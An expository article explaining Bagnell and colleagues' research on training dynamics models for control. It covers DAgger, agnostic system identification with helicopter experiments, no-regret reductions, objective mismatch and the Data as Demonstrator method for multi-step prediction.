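# J. Andrew Bagnell's work on learning dynamics models: agnostic system identification and Data as Demonstrator

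## Dynamics models, and what imitation learning has to do with them

A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and the action taken. Controllers for robots and aircraft use such models to plan, because they can test a plan on the model without risking the machine. System identification is the engineering term for building a model from observations, usually to design a controller. Between 2012 and 2016 J. Andrew Bagnell, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, published four papers with several co-authors on how to train these models. The main tools in these papers come from imitation learning, a neighbouring field in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. According to the leadership page of Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company that he co-founded, Bagnell was a professor at Carnegie Mellon from 2004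 to 2018 and is now the company's chief scientist and a consulting professor at the university.

### A helicopter that must hover

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated helicopter that has to hover over one point as their test case. The *state* is a list of 21 numbers that describe the helicopter at one instant, including its position, tilt and velocity. The *action* is the setting of the four controls at that instant. Each time step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a 20-second test flight has 400 steps. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next under some action. Because of gusts and other noise, the same state and action can lead to different next states, so the transition is described mathematically by a probability distribution over next states. The *cost* is a number assigned to each step, low near the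 hover point and high far from it. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and the engineer wants the policy with the lowest total cost.

The engineer specifies the cost function, so it is known exactly. The transitions are unknown, so a dynamics model is used in their place. The engineer can then compute a good policy for the model. If the model is linear and the cost function is quadratic, a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator finds the optimal policy exactly and quickly.

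Fitting the model is ordinary regression. Someone flies the helicopter and logs the state x, the action u and the next state at each step. Each log entry is a training example, with (x, u) as the input and the next state as the target. A linear model predicts Ax + Bu, and the fitting procedure picks the matrices A and B that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual next states. Venkatraman (2017), in *Training Strategies for Time Series*, a doctoral thesis that Bagnell co-supervised, lists neural networks, support vector machines, Gaussian processes and other learners that researchers have fitted in the same way. All these methods minimise the one-step error, which is the error in predicting the next state from a true state.

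A model with a small one-step error on the training data can still predict badly in states that the data lack. Suppose, as an invented example, that air drag reduces the helicopter's speed v, in metres per second, by 0.005v² at each step, and that the engineer fits a linear model, which can only subtract a fixed fraction of v. On recordings with speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1, least squares picks the fraction 0.00375, and the error in that range never exceeds 0.00125 metres per second. At a speed of 10, however, the true loss is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.0375, so the error is 370 times the worst one in training. The helicopter may well reach that speed, because the policy that the engineer computes from the model is often very different from whatever flew the helicopter during data collection, as Ross and Bagnell point out, and it leads to different states.

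Data from the whole range would only partly fix this. With speeds spread evenly from 0 to 10, the best fraction becomes 0.0375, and the error at a speed of 1 rises to 0.0325, 26 times what it was before. No linear model is right at both ends, so the choice of data determines where the model will be wrong.

A problem is *realizable* if the true system is among the models considered, and the *agnostic* setting doesn't assume that it is. The engineer's problem would have been realizable if the models had included a v² term, and a few clean measurements at low speed would then have determined the drag at every speed. Textbook system identification tries to excite every mode of the system to recover the true model, and Ross and Bagnell observed that its guarantees depend on realizability. In one of their helicopter tests, a delay of one time step in the controls was enough to break that assumption.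 With the delay, the current state no longer contains everything that determines the next one, so no model built on the current state alone can be correct.

### A copier that drifts

The same problem is easier to see in imitation learning. Suppose an expert pilot hovers the helicopter, and a policy is trained on the recordings to predict the pilot's action from the state, a method called behaviour cloning. Every training state comes from a flight that the expert had under control. When the policy makes its first mistake, the helicopter tilts in a way the pilot never allowed. The policy has no example of what to do there, so a second mistake becomes more likely.

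Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps T in the task. Suppose the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, and the copy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability ε at each, and up to T costly steps may follow it. For a flight of 400 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 160, out of a possible total of 400. If mistakes did not affect later states, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.4. The bound is a worst case, though some problems attain it.

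More demonstrations do not always help a program learn to imitate an expert. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010, presented at a conference in 2011) trained a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. When the program simply copied a human driver, it fell off at the same rate however many laps they added to the data, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained by copying got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning algorithm, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of Mario standing right next to one.

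### DAgger

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the helicopter it runs as follows.

1. Let the expert fly, record the states and the expert's actions, and train a first policy on them.
2. Let that policy fly, and record the states that it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the data gathered so far.
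5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert may also take control part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with useless states. This made little difference in the Mario experiment, where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage when the expert's share of control halved every round, and 2,980 without the expert's help. On the kart track, each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the policy had stopped falling off the track.

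DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of its policies has a total cost of at most the expert's plus uTε plus a constant. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can level a tilted helicopter within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. But if one wrong action means a crash, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the bound for copying.

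The ε also means something different in each bound, so comparing them directly slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. For copying, ε is the error rate on the expert's flights. For DAgger, it is the lowest error that any single policy in the class could reach on the states from all rounds, including those reached through the learner's mistakes, and the theorem does not guarantee that this error is small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also cautions that the improved bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee good performance from finite data. Ross and colleagues did prove a version for finitely many sampled flights, but it also takes the achievable training loss as given.

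### Regret and reductions

The proof behind DAgger comes from online learning, the study of prediction in rounds. In each round the learner commits to a model, then sees new data and suffers a loss. *Regret* compares the learner with the best single model chosen in hindsight. Over N rounds, with fᵢ for the learner's model in round i and ℓᵢ for that round's loss, the average regret is

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(fᵢ) − min over f of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(f).

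A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The simplest candidate is *follow-the-leader*, which in each round uses the model that would have done best on all the data so far.

For example, the "model" could be one fixed guess at how many centimetres the helicopter drifts sideways in a step, with squared error as the loss. Follow-the-leader first guesses 0, then guesses the average of the drifts seen so far. The best fixed guess in hindsight is 3 centimetres.

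| Round | Guess | Actual drift | Loss | Loss of the fixed guess 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The learner's average loss is 2 and that of the fixed guess is 0.5, so the average regret is 1.5. If the next four drifts are 2, 4, 2 and 4, the average regret over all eight rounds falls to about 0.84. But the fixed guess now has an average loss of 0.75, and no constant guess can reach zero loss on data that vary. A no-regret learner in a poor class of models therefore ends up only about as good as the best model in that class.

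DAgger retrains on all the data gathered so far, which makes it a follow-the-leader algorithm. Follow-the-leader has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, as squared error with a penalty on large coefficients does. Average regret then shrinks about as fast as 1/N after N rounds. This guarantee holds for any sequence of such losses, even one that an adversary picks, so it still applies when a policy influences its own future inputs. Ordinary learning theory doesn't cover that case because it assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution.

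The loss in round i is the error rate on the states that the i-th policy visits. No regret means that the policies' average error, each measured on its own states, is at most the best achievable error plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. At least one policy must do as well as the average, and that policy makes few errors in the states it visits, which plain copying could not guarantee.

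Theorists call such a proof a *reduction*. It guarantees that solving a simpler, known problem well gives a good solution to a harder one. Here the known problem is no-regret online learning, and any no-regret algorithm works.

Newer theory has narrowed the gap between copying and DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra proved that plain copying can also fall short of the expert by an amount that grows only linearly with the horizon, if the expert is deterministic and the policy applies the same rule at every step. The policy has to be trained on the logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability the policy gave to the expert's action. Without further assumptions, querying the expert cannot improve on this. Their main results, however, are for the realizable case, where the class of policies contains the expert's. For experts that make random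 errors, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues showed in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) that copying from recordings needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon, while a learner that can query the noisy expert in its own states needs only polynomially many rounds. The old contrast between T² and T is therefore no longer enough by itself to choose between the methods, and the case for DAgger is strongest where the expert is imperfect or the class of policies is too narrow. Researchers still build on DAgger, for example for language-model agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026).

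### Four papers and one idea

Like the copying pilot, a dynamics model makes mistakes that change its later inputs, either because a controller acts on its predictions or because the model takes its own last prediction as the next input. Bagnell and his co-authors therefore proposed training the model on the inputs it will receive in use. Labels are easier to get than in DAgger's original setting, where an expert must label every new state, because the correct answers come from the real system or from recordings of it.

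Stéphane Ross was first author of the 2012 paper, with Bagnell as the only co-author. It adapts DAgger to model learning, using data from the current controller's own flights and from a separate exploration distribution, and proves a bound on control performance in the agnostic case. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) presented Data as Demonstrator in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*. The method feeds a model its own predictions, whose errors can compound over many steps, and uses the recorded trajectory as the correction. The two 2016 papers, both co-written with Byron Boots of the Georgia Institute of Technology, deal with systems whose state is hidden. *Online Instrumental Variable Regression with Applications to Online Linear System Identification* (Venkatraman, Sun and colleagues, 2016) fits a linear model from streaming data and removes a bias that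 noise causes. It uses no-regret learners, but its main theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, so unlike the other papers it does not address the shift in inputs. *Learning to Filter with Predictive State Inference Machines* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015), which appeared at a conference in 2016 with Wen Sun as first author, addresses that shift by training a filter on its own earlier outputs. These outputs are beliefs about the hidden state, expressed as predictions of the next few observations.

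## Which data to train on: broad exploration or the states the controller visits

Textbook system identification recommends broad excitation, which means driving the controls so that the recordings contain every kind of response the system can give, then fitting one model to all of them. According to Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, this practice assumes that the recordings cover the whole range of states and actions, that data are practically unlimited, and that the fitted model holds everywhere. When these assumptions hold, an engineer can identify the system once and use the model for any task, including unforeseen ones. Likewise, if the model in the drag example has a v² term, it works for any controller that flies later.

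Broad excitation can also destroy the machine. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, criticised E³, an algorithm that keeps steering a system towards poorly modelled states until the model is accurate. On a helicopter, this can cause a crash. Their first crash happened when a human pilot moved the sticks through their extreme ranges to explore the limits of the flight envelope, and the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air.

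### Fly, refit, fly again

Control engineers often worked in rounds. They fitted a model to some initial recordings, computed a controller, tried it out, and collected more data where the model had failed. Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, used repeated attempts of this kind to teach a robot arm to swing up a pendulum after a demonstration. Copying the demonstrated motion was not enough. Adding a component that learned the task directly, without a model, also helped because it compensated for errors in the model's structure.

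Abbeel and Ng turned the practice into an algorithm with a guarantee:

1. Let a teacher fly, and record the states and actions.
2. Fit a dynamics model to all the data so far, and compute a near-optimal policy for it.
3. Fly that policy. Stop if it does about as well as the teacher. Otherwise add the new recordings to the data and go back to step 2.

Every flight is a best attempt at the task, so nobody has to put the helicopter into odd states on purpose. With high probability, the loop ends after a polynomial number of rounds with a policy nearly as good as the teacher's, or better. If a policy looks at least as good as the teacher's in the model but does worse in reality, the model must be wrong about that policy, because it has enough of the teacher's data to predict the teacher's results correctly. The policy must therefore visit states where the model is inaccurate. The new recordings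 improve the model there, and this can happen only a limited number of times, which is why the loop ends.

The argument requires the model to stay accurate on the teacher's states as data from other states accumulate. In the realizable case it does, because the true system fits all the data. Abbeel and Ng proved their theorem for finite systems and for systems that are linear in known features of the state. In the agnostic case, the model can become less accurate on the teacher's states. Suppose the teacher in the drag example flies at speeds up to 1 and the later policies fly at speeds up to 10. As the fast recordings accumulate, the fitted fraction rises from 0.00375 towards 0.0375, and the predictions at the teacher's speeds get worse. The loop can then settle on a poor policy, because the model no longer predicts that the teacher's way of flying performs better.

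### Batch: a single round of data

Ross and Bagnell first analyzed what a single round of data collection can guarantee in the agnostic case. Their *Batch* algorithm draws state-action pairs from an exploration distribution ν and observes the real system's next state for each. It then fits the best model in the class and computes a policy for that model. Batch explores broadly when ν is uniform, and it learns from demonstrations when ν is the distribution of an expert's states and actions.

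Later costs count for less in this analysis. A cost t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The bound uses five quantities:

- J(π) is the expected total discounted cost of policy π on the real system.
- ε_oc is the planning error, the amount by which a comparison policy beats the learned one inside the model. It is at most zero if the planner finds the model's optimal policy.
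- ε is the average model error on data from ν. For a single state and action, the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each next state, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- c(π) is the mismatch of policy π, the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often ν samples it. If a policy spends 5% of its time in a region that supplies 0.05% of the data, its mismatch is at least 100.
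- H = γ × (cost range) / (1 − γ)² converts model error into error in total cost.

Theorem 3.1 then holds for the learned policy π̂ and any comparison policy π′:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] H ε.

In words, the learned policy's cost is at most any other policy's cost, plus the planning error, plus the model error multiplied by H and by the average of the two mismatches. Ross and Bagnell constructed examples in which the two sides are equal, so no proof can tighten the bound in general.

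The mismatch of the comparison policy is unavoidable, since no method can be expected to match a policy that spends most of its time where there are hardly any data. The main weakness of Batch is the mismatch of the learned policy. Nobody knows that policy in advance, and planning tends to make its mismatch large, because the model may badly underestimate the cost where data are scarce, and a planner that searches for low cost will send the policy there.

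The best ν for Batch is therefore often uniform, as classically recommended. But the mismatch can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs. Dividing each of the helicopter's 21 state dimensions and 4 control dimensions into ten intervals gives 10²⁵ cells. Uniform sampling also usually requires being able to put the system into any state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real machine.

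### DAgger for model learning

Ross and Bagnell's remedy, the adaptation of DAgger, runs as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the model and compute a policy for it.
2. Draw about half of the new samples from ν and half from runs of the current policy on the real system.
3. Refit the model to all the data so far.
4. Compute a new policy for the new model, and go back to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep the policy with the lowest real cost, or choose one of the N policies at random before each run.

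Any no-regret learner can do the refitting in step 3. Theorem 4.1 covers both options in step 5:

J(best) ≤ J(mix) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c(π′) H [ε_mdl + ε_rgt].

"Best" is the policy with the lowest cost, and "mix" is the random choice. The planning error ε_oc is now averaged over the rounds. ε_mdl is the error of the best single model in the class on the combined data from all rounds. ε_rgt is the average regret, which goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The mismatch of the learned policy no longer appears.

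The even split is what removes it. Let e(π) be the average model error on the states and actions that a policy π visits on the real system, and e(ν) the error on the exploration data. A model that is accurate where a policy goes also predicts that policy's cost well, so a fair comparison of two policies needs accuracy in both places. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, a follow-up with Bagnell as a co-author, lay out this decomposition. With the constants of 2012 it reads

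J(π̂) − J(π′) ≤ ε_oc + ½ H [e(π̂) + e(π′)].

Batch keeps only e(ν) small, and each of the two errors can be as large as e(ν) times its policy's mismatch factor. In DAgger for model learning, half of each round's data comes from ν and half from the current policy π̂, so the error on that data is ½e(ν) + ½e(π̂). Only e(π′) has to be bounded in terms of e(ν), and it is at most c(π′)e(ν). Since c(π′) is never below 1, the sum of the two errors is at most 2c(π′) times the error on the round's data. Multiplying by ½H gives the factor c(π′)H in the theorem.

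The policy run in each round comes from a model fitted earlier, so that model was not fitted to the data from that round's runs. The no-regret guarantee covers this new data, as it does in imitation learning.

For example, if γ = 0.9 and costs are between 0 and 1, then H is 0.9/0.01 = 90 and the highest possible total cost is 10. Suppose the model error is 0.001, and the mismatch is 2 for the comparison policy and 100 for the learned policy. Ignoring planning error and regret, the learned policy's extra cost is at most ½ × 102 × 90 × 0.001 = 4.59 for Batch and 2 × 90 × 0.001 = 0.18 for DAgger.

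This comparison assumes the same model error in both cases, although the two errors are measured on different data. DAgger's model has to fit both the exploration data and the runs of every policy so far, and a limited class of models may fit that mixture less well. In the example, DAgger's error could be 25 times as large as Batch's before its bound was no better than Batch's.

### The helicopter tests

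Ross and Bagnell compared the methods on Abbeel and Ng's simulated helicopter. They repeated each test with the same 20 random seeds for every method. In the "nose-in funnel" test, the helicopter makes four full rotations around an axis at a fixed speed and distance, with its nose pointing inwards.

| Test | Model class | Samples per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, no delay | linear | 100 | 50 |
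| Hover, controls delayed by one step | linear | 100 | 100 |
| Nose-in funnel, no delay | linear, different at each time step | 500 | 100 |

The experiments used three exploration distributions: states and actions along the desired trajectory with a little noise added, flights by an expert controller, and flights by the same expert with noise added to the controls. The expert was a linear quadratic regulator, or an iterative version of it for the funnel, computed by linearising the simulator's true equations around the desired trajectory.

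DAgger for model learning beat Batch with every exploration distribution and always reached good performance in the end. Batch performed well with only one of the three distributions in each hover test. Abbeel and Ng's method improved on the initial policy and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert data after the first round. By the 50th round of the first hover test, expert data would have made up 2% of the dataset, too little to influence a linear model that cannot fit all the data. They also tried a model-free method, which adjusts the controller directly by estimating how each change affects performance. It improved only slightly with 100 samples per round, and was not competitive even with 500 per round for 100 rounds.

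In the hover tests, DAgger eventually beat the expert as well, although the expert was derived from the true equations. Strong noise and the delay, which the expert's design did not account for, kept pushing the helicopter away from the hover point and into states where a linearisation around that point is less accurate. DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter actually reached. No linear model was correct everywhere, so this model was more useful than one derived from the exact equations at a single point.

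The tests provide less evidence about broad excitation, because all three exploration distributions stay close to the task and Batch never had the wide coverage that the classical view recommends. The results show that a fixed set of recordings near the desired trajectory is a poor substitute for data from the controller's own flights, but not how a much larger and wider dataset would have done or what would happen on a real helicopter.

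### What the guarantee depends on

The main requirement is an exploration distribution ν that covers the states good policies visit. If ν misses them, c(π′) is huge and the bound is useless. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), on model-based imitation learning, similarly bounds the model error on a new set of states by the error on the training states times a density ratio. Without a bound on that ratio, no finite factor is guaranteed. Ross and Bagnell suggest taking ν from expert demonstrations, knowledge of the task or the desired trajectory. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead proposes searching for ν by training a policy whose reward is the model's one-step error and collecting data where that policy goes. On a real aircraft, this would bring back the danger that Abbeel and Ng described.

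The theorem's guarantee is also useful only if some model in the class fits the data well. In the example above, once the model error exceeds about 0.056, which corresponds to misplacing less than 3% of the probability, the DAgger bound passes the highest possible cost, 10, and guarantees nothing. Ross and Bagnell state that either the method finds a good policy, or no model in the class has low error on the combined data and the engineer needs a better class. That is still more informative than Batch, which can fit its training data well and still produce a bad controller. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a related difficulty in learning from a fixed dataset, where neither more data nor better coverage can correct a wrong class of functions.

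The last policy, which an engineer would naturally use, has no such guarantee. It has been trained on the most data and often did as well as the best one in the experiments. But to prove that it performs well, Ross and Bagnell had to assume that the states visited by successive policies settle into a small region, and nothing ensures that they will. Picking the best policy instead requires testing the candidates on the real system.

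### Accurate models and good controllers

Prediction error may be the wrong objective even when the model is trained on the right data. The model error in the theorems depends on the true transition probabilities, which the learner cannot observe, so in practice it maximises the likelihood of the recorded transitions. For linear models, this is ordinary regression. Likelihood gives an upper bound on the model error, but it penalises mistakes of the same size equally, whether or not they affect the controller's decisions.

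Lambert and colleagues called this problem *objective mismatch* and demonstrated it on cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. They took a trained neural-network model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and altered only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's likelihood on data from the original controller slightly improved. This is compatible with Theorem 4.1, since a bound that multiplies small errors by a large H cannot rank two models with moderate errors. But it means that a good score on held-out recordings is weak evidence of a good controller.

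Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to training data near the optimal trajectory. This helped with small datasets, but control got worse when all the data lay too close to that trajectory, because the model was unreliable as soon as the controller strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the optimal trajectory beforehand.

Vemula and colleagues changed the loss to compare the true and predicted next states by *value*, the total future cost that the current model predicts from each state under the current policy. In one test, the model class contained only two models of a small decision tree. One was correct only at the first choice, which was decisive, and the other was wrong only there. Maximum likelihood selected the second model, which makes fewer mistakes but leads to the wrong decision. The value-based loss came to favour the first. This loss is hard to use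 in large problems because the values are difficult to compute accurately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such value-aware training a partial answer to objective mismatch.

A rare rule can cause the same problem when the model is a program. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had language models write the rules of a board game as a program, which a planner used to choose moves. One tiebreak rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of competently played ones. A program without that rule could pass a test on random games with 100% accuracy, and it was right about at least 98% of the states the planner visited. Yet the planner using it scored 0.404 per game against an opponent that planned with the true rules, compared with 0.495 in an equal match. Adding DAgger-style data from the planner's own games did not help, because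 the language models translated the rules they were given and did not infer the missing one from examples. The learner therefore did not meet the assumption in Theorem 4.1 that it eventually does about as well as the best model in its class.

### The cost of planning every round

DAgger for model learning solves a new planning problem in each round. Ross and Bagnell suggested starting from the previous round's solution, since the model often changes only slightly. In the worst case, though, the number of steps in the model needed to find the optimal policy grows exponentially with the horizon.

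In a 2023 follow-up, Vemula and colleagues avoid full planning with an algorithm called LAMPS. It improves the policy only at states drawn from the exploration distribution, which takes polynomial effort. They reran a 2012 task in which a helicopter has to follow a desired trajectory. The 2012 method ran its planner to convergence in every round, while LAMPS made a single planning pass along the desired trajectory. With the same amount of real data, LAMPS found a better policy and called the solver far less often. However, LAMPS depends more on ν, because the mismatch factor now multiplies the planning error as well as the model error.

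Vemula and colleagues also added exploration data to MBPO, a standard model-based method that otherwise trains its model mainly on the current policy's experience. On simulated walking robots, the modified version needed fewer real interactions to learn, which supports the 2012 recipe's use of exploration data when the model is a neural network.

The other half, data from the controller's own behaviour, has a more mixed record with some newer planners. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, adapted DAgger to a neural network that predicts compressed representations of images. Their planner improves a sequence of actions by following the network's gradients. They ran the planned actions in a simulator, recorded what happened and retrained the network on the results. Success on a maze task rose from 68% to 88%, but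 it stayed at 76% on a pushing task and at 80% on another navigation task. Training on inputs perturbed to increase the network's error raised the three figures to 98%, 92% and 96%, apparently because it smoothed the landscape the planner searches. The test differs from the 2012 recipe because the retraining step, as they list it, uses only the planner's trajectories and no exploration data.

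## What to train for: the next step or many steps of the model's own predictions

As well as the training data, we have to choose which error the model should minimise. Nearly all the methods in the previous section minimise the one-step error, but a planner usually needs to predict the system's state many steps ahead. The common way to do this is to feed each prediction back into the model as its next input. This chain of predictions is called a *rollout*, and the error along it is the multi-step error.

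One-step training has a strong practical case. For a linear model without controls, the fit minimises

Σ ‖xₜ₊₁ − Axₜ‖²,

which is convex in A and has a closed-form solution. The multi-step version compares every recorded state with a prediction made from the first state alone:

Σ ‖xₜ − Aᵗx₀‖².

This loss is not convex, as Venkatraman points out, because A is now raised to powers. If the state is a single number, the one-step loss is a parabola in A, while the loss for a 30-step rollout is a polynomial of degree 60. One-step training also works with any regression method. If the system is deterministic and the fitted model is exactly right, its rollouts are right too.

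Another option is to fit a separate model for each horizon, such as one that predicts ten steps ahead directly. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) credits such direct models with success in predictive control. But this approach requires many models, and predicting at a horizon without its own model means chaining them, which again feeds predictions back in as inputs. Venkatraman also cites a 2006 comparison by Marcellino and colleagues in which chained one-step models forecast better than direct ones.

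### How one-step errors compound

The *Lipschitz constant* L of a model is the most by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. Suppose the model's error is at most ε whenever it starts from a true state. Each step of a rollout then adds up to ε of new error and multiplies the existing error by up to L. After the model has reused its own output T times, the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ).

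With ε = 0.01 and T = 30, the bound is 0.31 if L is 1 and about 1.82 if L is 1.1. If L is 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. Venkatraman gives a linear example in which the error does grow exponentially, so the bound is not merely pessimistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still includes a bound of this form and notes that many practical methods keep their rollouts short.

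A model with L below 1 avoids this growth, but its predictions tend to settle at a constant value, so it simulates a waving flag or a swinging pendulum poorly. Many real systems operate near the limit of stability, where a small fitting error can make the model unstable.

Two models with the same one-step error can also behave very differently in a rollout. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) illustrates this with a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the centre is moving, but the model can predict everything else perfectly. The model with the lowest possible one-step error predicts the bullseye wrongly. Its next input is then an image unlike any in its training data, and it makes further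 errors until the targets disappear, so it is essentially useless for planning. Another model makes the same mistakes on real images but still makes sensible predictions from a faulty one, so the targets remain in its rollout.

### Differentiating through the rollout

If the model is differentiable, an engineer can minimise the multi-step loss directly with *backpropagation through time*, which runs the rollout, measures the error at every step and applies the chain rule backwards through all the steps. Each update therefore accounts for how a change at one step affects later ones.

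This targets the right error, but the search can stop at a local minimum, and the gradients are hard to work with. If a model multiplies a single number by a, starting from 1, its 30th prediction is a³⁰, which changes with a at a rate of 30a²⁹. That rate is about 0.05 when a is 0.8 and about 5,900 when a is 1.2. Engineers shorten or cap the gradients to keep training stable, but this loses information about long-range effects. Venkatraman knew of no formal guarantee for the multi-step error of such methods, and they can't train decision trees or random forests, which have no gradients. The steps of a rollout also have to follow one another, so training is less parallel and uses more memory, as *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) notes.

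Training on rollouts can still help. In *Autoregressive long-horizon prediction of plasma edge dynamics* (2025), a neural network trained only on the next step had an error of 40% over full rollouts, while networks trained on longer rollouts had errors below 10%. These errors were measured on the two trajectories used in training. All the networks were accurate over 50 to 100 steps. The gain was smaller in *Learning Aerosol Coagulation Dynamics in Latent Space with a Scale-Covariant Neural ODE* (2026), which models how airborne particles merge. Multi-step training reduced the error after 48 simulated hours from 5.58% to 4.54%, and part of that reduction may come from other differences between the two training set-ups.

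### Data as Demonstrator

Data as Demonstrator (DaD) trains on rollouts without differentiating through them. It works as follows:

1. Turn the recorded trajectories into pairs of a state and the next state, and fit a first model to them.
2. Start the model at the first state of each recording and let it run on its own predictions for the length of the recording.
3. Pair each predicted state x̂ₜ with the recorded next state xₜ₊₁.
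4. Add these pairs to all the data so far, refit the model, and go back to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep the model with the lowest multi-step error on validation trajectories.

The fitting in step 4 is still ordinary one-step regression, so any regression method can do it, including a random forest.

DAgger would ask an expert what should happen at each predicted state. Here, that would mean putting the real system into that state and measuring what happens next, which may be impossible. Putting a helicopter into a wrongly predicted state, such as upside down, is dangerous. Other predicted states cannot exist. A pendulum on a string of length 1 always stays on a circle, but an imperfect model will place it slightly off the circle. DaD instead takes its corrections from the recording, which shows where the system actually was at every time step. This teaches the model to return to the recorded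 path.

In imitation learning terms, the model is the policy, its prediction is the action, and the recorded next state is the expert's action. The "environment" passes the prediction on as the next input. This correspondence let Venkatraman and colleagues apply DAgger's guarantees. The loss on a pair from the model's own rollout compares the model's prediction from x̂ₜ with xₜ₊₁. That prediction is the next state of the rollout, so a small loss on these pairs is a small multi-step error.

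Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single model in hindsight on the rollouts from all N rounds. The first theorem covers any bounded loss and any no-regret learner. It guarantees that at least one model in the sequence has an average loss on its own rollouts of at most ε_N plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. The second theorem covers linear and kernel regression with a regularised squared loss. It guarantees that some model's total error over a rollout is at most a constant times Tε_N, where T is the horizon, after a number of rounds proportional to T up to logarithmic factors.

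The bound that grows in proportion to T is not directly comparable to the exponential one, because their errors are measured on different data. The ε in the exponential bound is the error from true states. The ε_N in the other bound also includes the error from wrongly predicted states, and it can be large if no model in the class fits both. The theorems also require a fresh set of recordings in every round, but in practice DaD reuses one batch. They do not identify which model is good, so step 5 needs validation data.

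### Corrections that are not true transitions

Suppose, for example, that the true system multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step, the recorded path is 1, 0.9, 0.81, and the starting model multiplies by 0.95. The model predicts 0.95 from the first state. DaD's correction pairs this prediction with the recorded third state, 0.81, although the true system would go from 0.95 to 0.855. Each refit uses least squares on the two recorded pairs and all the corrections so far.

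| Round | Multiplier before | Correction added | Where the true system would go | Multiplier after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| 2 | 0.884 | 0.884 → 0.81 | 0.796 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.891 | 0.891 → 0.81 | 0.802 | 0.895 |

The first correction lowers the multiplier below the true value. Later corrections raise it again, and with more rounds it approaches 0.9, where the corrections agree with the recording. Ordinary regression on the two recorded pairs would have given exactly 0.9 without any corrections. When the data are clean and the model class contains the true system, DaD can't improve on regression and can temporarily make the model worse. It is useful in the agnostic case, where some error is unavoidable and the model has to recover from it.

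Corrections can also contradict each other. If two rollouts pass through the same predicted state but their recorded states differ at that point, the learner gets two targets for one input. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues acknowledge in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that either such conflicts prevent the method from finding a model or the guarantee holds.

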